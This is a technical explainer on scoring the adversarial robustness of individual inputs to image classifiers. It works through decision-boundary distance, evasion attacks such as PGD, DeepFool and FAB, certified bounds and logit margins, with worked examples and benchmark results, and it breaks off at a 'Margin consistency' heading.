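# Scoring the Robustness of Individual Inputs by Boundary Distance and High-Frequency Reliance

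## Decision boundaries, evasion attacks and image frequencies

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep making correct predictions when someone alters its inputs to cause a mistake. Researchers usually report it as one percentage for a whole model, computed over thousands of test inputs. But robustness varies a good deal from input to input, which a single percentage doesn't show. The same model can classify one photograph correctly after every change within the attacker's limits and misclassify another after a change that no person would notice.

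Two families of measures score inputs one at a time. Boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. High-frequency reliance is how much the prediction depends on fine detail in the image. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) proposed combining the two in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, and both measures use a little geometry.

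### Classifiers and their boundaries

An image classifier assigns a class label to an image. It receives the image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels, usually scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test set in this field, contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, horse and ship. Each photograph is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

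The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for ship become probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't change the prediction.

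Suppose someone gradually alters the cat photograph so that the dog logit rises and the cat logit falls. At some point the two are equal, and beyond it the classifier predicts dog. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. It divides the space of images into regions, one or more for each class. For a neural network, its shape is too complicated to write down.

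### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack alters an input to push it across the model's decision boundary while the model is in use. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. Its example of evasion is a stop sign altered slightly so that a classifier labels it a speed-limit sign.

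An attacker has a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), that limits how much the image can change. Without this limit the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If *x* is the image and *δ* is the change to it, the attack succeeds when the classifier mislabels *x + δ* and the size of *δ* is at most ε.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the L-infinity budget lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 levels.

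These budgets allow different changes, so a boundary distance means little unless the norm is known. An attacker who uses the whole L-infinity budget on all 3,072 values makes a change with an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that L2 budget changes each value by only 2.3 levels. But an attacker could instead use it to change a single value by half its range, which exceeds the L-infinity budget.

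The standard way to look for a successful *δ* is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. It needs access to the model's internals, because it follows the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. Under the L-infinity norm the procedure has four steps:

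1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each number whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number by a small fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε (the "projection"), then return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over.

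In one line, with *t* counting the rounds and *y* the correct label:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\epsilon}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta^{t-1}, y)\right)\right)$$

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their training images using ten steps of size α = 2/255, with a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255. Together the steps total 20/255, enough to move any pixel value across its whole permitted range.

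PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point, so it may stop at a local peak and miss a successful perturbation elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The test covered only five images and one kind of search, and it does not guarantee that PGD will find a successful perturbation for any particular input if one exists.

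Adversarial training runs an attack of this kind inside the training loop and fits the model to the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, in which the attack looks for the perturbation with the highest loss and training looks for the model parameters *θ* that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

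### Robust accuracy, and what it hides

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice an input counts as robust when a set of strong attacks has failed on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the resulting figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and also accepts evaluations with attacks tailored to a particular defence. The choice of attack makes a modest difference for the usual models. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack tends to be about 1% higher than under AutoAttack.

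Ordinary training gives almost no protection against evasion attacks. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, reports the following top RobustBench results as of July 2026.

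| Test set | Norm and budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, larger photographs) | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records have stood for some time. All four come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a filter to models that had already been adversarially trained. The filter replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which leaves an attacker less variation to exploit. It raised the CIFAR-10 record under the L-infinity norm from 73.71% to 75.28%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and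 colleagues, 2025) came very close with adversarial training alone, reporting 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% without an attack.

Perfect robust accuracy is probably not the right target. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, however much computing power went into training. In a small study, they also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. A short distance between an input and the boundary therefore usually points to a weakness of the model, but some photographs need a change of only a few levels per pixel to look like something else.

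The link between the percentage and the single input is simple. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define a model as ε-robust at an input when no perturbation smaller than ε changes its prediction there. The boundary distance *d(x)* is the largest ε for which this holds. If an input has the right label and lies farther than ε from the boundary, no attack within the budget can succeed; if it lies closer, some perturbation does. Robust accuracy over *n* test inputs with labels *y* and predictions *ŷ* is therefore a count:

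$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \hat{y}(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ d(x_i) > \epsilon\,\}$$

Take ten invented inputs and two invented models, with L-infinity distances in units of 1/255.

| Input | Distance, model A | Distance, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 7 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 15 | 18 |
| 9 | 20 | 9 |
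| 10 | 11 (wrong label) | 5 |

At a budget of 8/255, model A has a robust accuracy of 50%, because it classifies inputs 5 to 9 correctly and their boundary distances exceed the budget. Input 10 does not count because A already misclassifies it, and its distance of 11 means only that the wrong answer is stable. Model B also scores 50%, on inputs 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9. The models' scores match at 4/255 (70%) and 16/255 (10%) too, so these figures do not distinguish them. Yet an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can fool A but not B on input 1, and B but not A on input 5. Whether a photograph is robust therefore depends on the model.

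Robust accuracy calculated from estimated boundary distances is close to the figure from AutoAttack. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the distance from each of the 10,000 test images to the decision boundary for a range of adversarially trained models. The share of images that were correctly classified and farther than 8/255 from the boundary differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. Both figures come from attacks, so both could be too high despite agreeing.

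### Image frequencies

Distance measures how much an image has to change, but not what kind of change causes the misclassification. Researchers use frequency to describe the kind of change. The frequency of an image pattern is the rate at which pixel values change from one place to the next. A clear sky is low-frequency, while fur or gravel has a lot of high-frequency content.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) separates the two. It rewrites an image as a weighted sum of cosine patterns, from coarse to fine, and the weights are the coefficients. The smallest case is an image with two grey pixels, *x₁* and *x₂*, which has just two coefficients:

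$$\text{low} = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{high} = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The low coefficient measures overall brightness, and the high coefficient measures the contrast between neighbours. For pixels of 0.6 and 0.4, the coefficients are about 0.707 and 0.141. The inverse DCT recovers the pixels exactly, with *x₁* = (low + high)/√2 and *x₂* = (low − high)/√2.

A low-pass filter sets the coefficients above some cut-off to zero and transforms the result back into pixels. Here it removes the high coefficient and leaves two pixels of 0.5, which have the original brightness but no contrast. A high-pass filter removes the low coefficient instead and leaves 0.1 and −0.1, the contrast without the brightness. Adding the two filtered images restores the original. Each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 coefficients, which Nayak and colleagues describe as a grid with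 the lowest frequencies in the top left corner and the highest in the bottom right. Low-pass filtering blurs the photograph, while high-pass filtering keeps mainly edges and texture.

The division by √2 makes the transform orthonormal, which means that it preserves L2 length. For two pixels one can check this directly:

$$\text{low}^2+\text{high}^2=\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2+(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}=x_1^2+x_2^2$$

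The DCT only rotates the axes and may mirror them, so it preserves L2 length at any image size. A researcher can therefore divide a perturbation's squared L2 length exactly among the frequency bands. The DCT does not preserve the L-infinity norm. In a two-pixel image, for example, changing both pixels by 0.03 gives a largest pixel change of 0.03 but a low-frequency coefficient of 0.042.

Two classifiers can have decision boundaries equally far from an image but rely on different frequencies. Suppose one toy classifier labels a two-pixel image "bright" if its low coefficient exceeds 0.607, and another labels it "striped" if its high coefficient exceeds 0.041. The image with pixels 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels and lies 0.1 from each boundary in the L2 norm. A low-pass filter leaves the "bright" label unchanged but removes the "striped" label. So for any model and any input, we need to know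 both how far away the boundary is and what the prediction is based on.

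## Bounding the distance to the nearest decision boundary

An input's boundary distance is very hard to compute exactly for a neural network of practical size, so researchers bound it from above and below. A successful attack proves that the distance is no larger than the change the attack made to the input. A mathematical proof can show that no change below some smaller size will alter the network's prediction.

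Write *ŷ(x)* for the class the model predicts on input *x*, and *n* for the number of pixel values. The boundary distance in the norm *p* is

$$d_p(x)=\inf\{\,\|\delta\|_p \;:\; \hat{y}(x+\delta)\neq\hat{y}(x),\ \ x+\delta\in[0,1]^n\,\}$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value in its valid range. The infimum is the largest number that no successful perturbation's size falls below. It replaces the minimum because the two highest scores tie on the boundary and the prediction changes only beyond it, so there may be no smallest successful perturbation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls the L2 version of this quantity, without the pixel limits, the robustness of the classifier at a point.

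### The exact distance for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes one score, *g(x) = w·x + b*, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where *g* = 0. To reach it, a perturbation has to cancel the score, so *w·δ* = −*g(x)*. Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

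$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1$$

The norm *q* is called the dual of *p*. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of the absolute values. Some perturbation always reaches the limit exactly, so, leaving the pixel range aside, the distance is

$$d_p(x)=\frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_q}$$

With *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and *x* = (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The L2 length of *w* is 5, so the L2 distance is 8/5 = 1.6. The shortest L2 perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and ends at (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero. The L1 length of *w* is 7, so the L-infinity distance is 8/7, or about 1.14. The L-infinity perturbation lowers both coordinates by 8/7, because moving the second coordinate as far as the first does not increase the perturbation's L-infinity size.

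With more than two classes there is one such boundary between the predicted class *c* and each rival *k*, and the nearest one sets the distance:

$$d_p(x)=\min_{k\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_k(x)}{\|w_c-w_k\|_q}$$

The class with the nearest boundary isn't always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose the predicted class scores 10 and two other classes score 8 and 4. If the weight differences have lengths 1 and 6, the first boundary is 2/1 = 2 away and the second is 6/6 = 1 away. So the logit margin, which is 2 here, doesn't determine the distance to the nearest boundary without the lengths of the weight differences.

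### DeepFool

A neural network's boundary is curved, but over a short enough range the network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradients of its scores. DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly:

1. At the current point, which is the original image in the first round, compute the score of every class and its gradient with respect to the image.
2. For each rival class, divide the score gap by the length of the gradient difference. This is the distance to that class's boundary if the network were linear.
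3. Move straight to the closest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the prediction has not changed, return to step 1.
5. Add up the moves and multiply the total by 1.02, because the search often ends on the boundary and not beyond it.

The distance estimate is the length of the total perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's search usually took fewer than three rounds. For one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's length. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, needed 12%. An older optimisation method needed 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

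DeepFool stops soon after it reaches a boundary and does not check whether another part of it is closer. A two-dimensional example shows that the resulting error can be large. Let *g* = 2 − *x₁* − *x₂²*, with no limits on the coordinates, and start from the input (0, 0), where *g* = 2. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves to (2, 0) and estimates a distance of 2, or 2.04 with the final multiplication. But the boundary curves back on both sides, and its nearest points, (0.5, 1.22) and (0.5, −1.22), are 1.32 away.

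### Searches for a smaller perturbation

Later attacks, which researchers call minimum-norm attacks, try harder to keep the perturbation short. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, included its length in the quantity that the search minimises. If *Z* stands for the logits and *t* for the wrong class the attacker wants, their L2 attack looks for the perturbation that minimises

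$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\left(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\,0\right)$$

The second term falls to zero once *t* has the highest logit. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If *c* is too small, the perturbation never changes the prediction, and if it is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest *c* that works, and it starts from several random points to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum. Each search targets one class, so the boundary distance is the length of the shortest perturbation found across all the wrong classes.

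Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the second term and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss and until then the most common choice.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which is closer to DeepFool. It also replaces the boundary with a flat approximation in every round, but it projects both the current point and the original input onto that approximation and moves to a weighted average of the two results. This pulls the search back towards the input. Whenever the new point has a different label from the input, FAB records it, moves 10% of the way back to the input and continues. It can also restart from random points that are half as far from the input as the closest adversarial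 example found so far.

In the toy example, a restart might begin at (0, 1), where the flat approximation of the boundary is the line *x₁* + 2*x₂* = 3. The current point projects to (0.2, 1.4) and the original input to (0.6, 1.2). If the second projection has a weight of one tenth, the highest that Croce and Hein allowed on CIFAR-10, the average is (0.24, 1.38), which is across the boundary and only 1.40 from the input. The next round reduces the distance to 1.35, close to the true 1.32. Without the restart, FAB would follow DeepFool to (2, 0), because the gradient at (0, 0) has no *x₂* component.

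Croce and Hein tested the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using five L2 budgets for each. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. All three averages cover the same models and images, so roughly a fifth of the images counted as robust under DeepFool only because it missed a perturbation within the budget.

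PGD works within a fixed budget, so researchers estimate the distance by running it with different budgets. They double the budget after each failure and halve it after each success until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then narrow the gap by binary search.

### Searches that see only the predicted label

All these methods need gradients, which an outsider attacking a deployed system usually can't get. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the predicted label is enough. Their Boundary Attack starts from a large perturbation that already causes a misclassification, such as an image of random noise that the model assigns to another class. It then makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original constant, followed by a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong.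 The attack adapts its step sizes to the shape of the boundary. Any smooth boundary is nearly flat at a small enough scale, so about half of all sideways moves should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps.

The Boundary Attack's random walk did surprisingly well. Brendel and colleagues reported median squared perturbations per pixel value. Converted to L2 distances, the medians for their CIFAR-10 network are about 0.13 for both the Boundary Attack and DeepFool, 0.15 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.28 for the fast gradient sign method. On the three ImageNet networks, DeepFool found the shortest perturbations and the Boundary Attack came second.

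The Boundary Attack's successors use queries more efficiently. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) repeats three operations. It estimates which way the boundary faces by making small random changes to an image at the boundary and observing which ones alter the label. It then steps in that direction, into the region of the wrong class, and runs a binary search back towards the original image until it meets the boundary again. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the method to classifiers with random outputs, the step size is the current distance divided by the square root of the round number. In the comparison *Back in Black* (2021), HopSkipJump beats the Boundary Attack on both median perturbation size and success rate.

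*ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the image. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, so the attack can skip the precise binary search for where each direction meets the boundary. This saves queries when the aim is to fool the model, but a distance score still requires the exact crossing point.

### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack can only bound the distance from above, so a weak one makes an input look safer than it is. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it gives no bound.

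Defensive distillation, an early defence, became the standard example of why a failed attack doesn't show that the nearest decision boundary is far away. It trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it had cut the success rate of the attacks of the day from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image they tried, finding short perturbations that the older attacks had missed.

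The usual cause of such failures is gradient masking, in which the gradients are uninformative although adversarial examples lie nearby. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model that kept 90.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 under a standard PGD attack. When they divided all its logits by a million, which changes no prediction, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with larger steps. The original logits were so far apart that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero. FAB, which uses only the direction of the boundary and not the size of the gradient, reduced robust accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

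Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, used the fast gradient sign method to find upper bounds on distance. When they trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss, many inputs far from the boundary had gradients of exactly zero, and the method became much less effective there. They had chosen it for speed and needed it only at short distances. It would be a poor choice for scoring individual images, since the errors would fall mostly on images far from the boundary.

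### Lower bounds from exact verification and Lipschitz constants

A lower bound guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size changes the classifier's prediction, including perturbations that no attack has tried. The most thorough way to get one is exact verification. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the set of units passing on values is fixed, the whole network is linear. A solver can therefore treat each possible set as a linear problem and discard those that cannot occur.

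Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and others published in 2017, checks whether any input within distance *δ* of *x* gets a different label. It either proves that the boundary distance is at least *δ* or finds an adversarial example, which gives an upper bound. A binary search over *δ* then converges on the exact distance. The problem is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of units, and in 2017 the limit was a few hundred units. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that faster methods followed. AI2, an analyser described in *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020), handled networks of more than 1,200 units in minutes where Reluplex took hours. AI2 saves time by tracking approximate ranges of values, so it may fail to prove a bound that is true.

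An approach that requires less computation bounds how fast the score can change. If *g* is the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's, and *g* changes by at most *L* (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance, then no perturbation shorter than *g(x)/L* can close the gap. For a linear classifier, *L* equals the dual norm of the weights, and the bound is the exact distance.

The quick way to find a valid *L* for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the result is usually far too large. For example, if one layer stretches one coordinate tenfold and shrinks another tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse, together they change nothing and the true constant is 1. The product of the two layers' constants is 100, which makes the distance bound 100 times smaller than the true constant would give.

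A local constant, valid only near the input, gives a better bound. In the toy example, the gradient has length 1 at the input but grows with *x₂*. Within 0.94 of the input, its length is at most 2.13, so *g* can fall by at most 0.94 × 2.13 ≈ 2, which is just enough to reach zero. The boundary is therefore at least 0.94 away, and FAB's perturbation shows that it is at most 1.35 away. The true distance is 1.32. For a real network with many layers, however, the largest gradient in a region is hard to find.

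### CLEVER, an estimate without a guarantee

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed estimating that largest gradient from samples. Its method, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), takes batches of random points around the input, computes the gradient length of the score gap at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then estimates the largest value in the whole region using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The CLEVER score is the score gap divided by this estimate.

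The method needs no attack and runs on ImageNet networks. In tests on 11 networks, the average L2 perturbation found by the Carlini-Wagner attack was close to the CLEVER score. This is encouraging, but both values are estimates. The formula would give a lower bound if the gradient estimate were never too small, but sampling can easily miss a narrow region with a steep gradient, which makes the score too high.

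Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, objected in 2018 that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one. He also argued that gradient masking makes CLEVER unreliable, as it does attacks. For example, if a network first rounds its inputs to a few levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then estimates that the network's output hardly changes and reports a very large distance, even though a small perturbation can push a pixel over a rounding threshold. The CLEVER team replied the same year with an extension for networks with this kind of non-differentiable input step. The extension replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This handles masking that the evaluator knows about, but the CLEVER score is still not a guarantee.

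### Certified radii from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a real guarantee for networks of any size, but for a modified classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy, and predicts the class that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top class has a probability of at least *p* under noise of standard deviation *σ*, where *p* is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

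$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It gives the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of the distribution lies.

The formula follows from the linear case. If the original model has a flat boundary at distance *d*, the label stays the same when the noise component perpendicular to that boundary is less than *d*, which has probability Φ(*d*/*σ*). Setting this equal to *p* and solving for *d* gives *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). By the theorem, the flat boundary is the worst case, so no other model with the same *p* has a smaller radius.

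With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 0.58, slightly more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. This radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original model may still have adversarial examples within it. The original model mislabels up to 1% of the noisy copies, and one of the points it mislabels could lie right beside the input. An attacker could use such a point against the original model, even though these points are too rare to change the smoothed classifier's majority vote.

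The evaluator also has to estimate *p* by sampling, which limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the evaluator can say with 99% confidence only that *p* exceeds 0.9954, so the radius at *σ* = 0.25 cannot exceed 0.65. Very robust inputs therefore all receive the same score unless the evaluator draws more samples. *p* also measures the original model's average-case robustness, which is different from its boundary distance.

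### How close attacks come to the exact distance

Computing the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary shows how much an attack overestimates it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, 2017) used Reluplex to compute exact distances for a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 units each, and for an adversarially trained copy. They tested ten images with all nine wrong labels for each, giving 90 cases per network and norm. In each case, they started from a Carlini-Wagner perturbation and used Reluplex to search for the smallest one.

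| Network and norm | Cases solved exactly | Mean distance, Carlini-Wagner | Mean exact distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

On the standard network under L1, Reluplex finished only 6 cases, too few for a conclusion.

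The average error is only about a tenth, but individual errors can be much larger. In many instances the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the one the attack had found. For one image of a 9, the reductions ranged from 21% to 47% across the target labels. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction for most targets and converged to a worse local minimum, and random starting points did not help much. Errors like these tend to affect all targets of the same image, so taking the shortest result over the nine labels may not remove them. Two images whose estimated distances differ by 20% could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

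Adversarial training can make a model much more robust overall but leave some inputs more fragile than before. In the 35 L-infinity cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, the mean exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, but the distance fell in seven of those cases, by 12.8% on average.

Nobody can run this check on the large networks that researchers usually attack. As the next best reference, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used the shortest distance that any of its attacks found for each image. It ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of them on four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 passes through the model per image.

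They scored each attack by its "optimality". An attack scores 100% if it matches the reference distance on every image, and 0% if it finds no adversarial example within the largest reference distance. The score is not a percentage error in distance. If the reference distances for three images are 1, 2 and 5 and an attack finds 2, 3 and 5, its optimality is 71%. The table gives the L2 results on CIFAR-10 for four attacks. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, here combined with a search over budgets. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) follows the gradient's direction and sets the perturbation's size separately, shrinking it after each success and enlarging it after each failure.

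| CIFAR-10 model | APGD | DDN | FAB | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.9% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 67.2% |
| Certified defence | 81.1% | 88.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 96.6% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.0% | 96.6% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 92.8% | 83.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

DeepFool is far behind on every model, and its shortfall varies too much between models for a fair comparison of their distances. Croce and Hein had shown that FAB withstands masking caused by the scale of the logits, but it almost completely fails on the defence in the last row, which uses an activation function that makes the gradients themselves misleading.

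The software can matter as much as the algorithm. On ImageNet under the L2 norm, APGD had an optimality of 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in the original code, which used a different loss by default. In another library, APGD restarted five times by default and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets.

No attack reached 100% on average in any norm, so even the best attacks missed some shorter perturbations that others found. Anyone who needs distances for single images should run several different attacks and keep the shortest result for each image, as Cinà and colleagues did for their reference. The result is still an upper bound, and no exact distance is available for comparison on a network of this size.

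## Estimating the distance from a model's outputs

Running several attacks on an image and keeping the shortest perturbation works in a laboratory, but it is too slow for a system in use. The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, which would take 10 seconds at 5 milliseconds a pass. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a time limit of tens of milliseconds for a self-driving car's perception system and hundreds for content moderation. At that speed, these limits allow anywhere from a few passes to just under 200, too few for several such attacks.

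The logit margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, takes only one forward pass to compute. A near tie between two classes suggests that the input is close to the boundary between them, though the earlier example with logits of 10, 8 and 4 showed that this inference can fail even for a linear classifier. In 2024 Ngnawé and colleagues worked out when the logit margin can replace boundary distance, and tested it on adversarially trained models.

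### From logits to distances between features

Most image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor *h*, which contains nearly all the layers, turns the image *x* into a list of numbers *z = h(x)*, called features. A final linear layer then computes the logit of each class *k* as *f_k = w_k·z + b_k*. Because the logits are linear in the features, the earlier formula for linear classifiers gives the exact distance from *z* to the nearest boundary in feature space. For each rival class *k*, the formula divides the logit gap *f_c − f_k*, where *c* is the predicted class, by the length of *w_c − w_k*, and then takes the smallest result.

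Now assume that the weight vectors of the classes are equally spaced, so that every weight difference has the same length *C*. The nearest boundary is then always the one with the runner-up class, and the distance is proportional to the logit margin *m(x)*:

$$d_{\text{feat}}(x)=\frac{1}{C}\left(f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}f_k(x)\right)=\frac{m(x)}{C}$$

Real networks meet this assumption only roughly, but the error is small. Ngnawé and colleagues compared how well the exact feature distance and the logit margin ranked images by boundary distance in 26 models. The two measures' rank correlations with boundary distance differed by at most 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

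The derivation covers only the features, but an attacker changes pixels, and a feature extractor can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large logit margin at a point and still change arbitrarily fast around it. Their construction has two logits, *A − nt* and 0, where *t* is the distance moved in one direction. The margin at the starting point is *A*, and the boundary is *A/n* away. With *A* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, the boundary is 0.01 away. With *A* = 2 and *n* = 10, it is 0.2 away, twenty times as far despite the smaller margin.

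The raw logit margins of two models are not comparable. For example, Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, used a new training method that raised the average margin of a CIFAR-100 network by 58%, from 2.31 to 3.64, and lowered its average sensitivity to random noise from 4.87 to 3.52. The ratio of margin to sensitivity, which is the better guide to distance, rose by a factor of 2.2. Khazem estimated sensitivity from ten noise samples per image, so the ratio is not a guaranteed radius. The paper also lists the same two average margins for a different network, which may be a copying error.

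The construction of Asante and colleagues does not rule out using the margin to rank inputs within one model. Their classifier has the same slope everywhere, so a larger margin always means a larger distance. The margin can misrank inputs when the slope varies from input to input.

### Margin consistency

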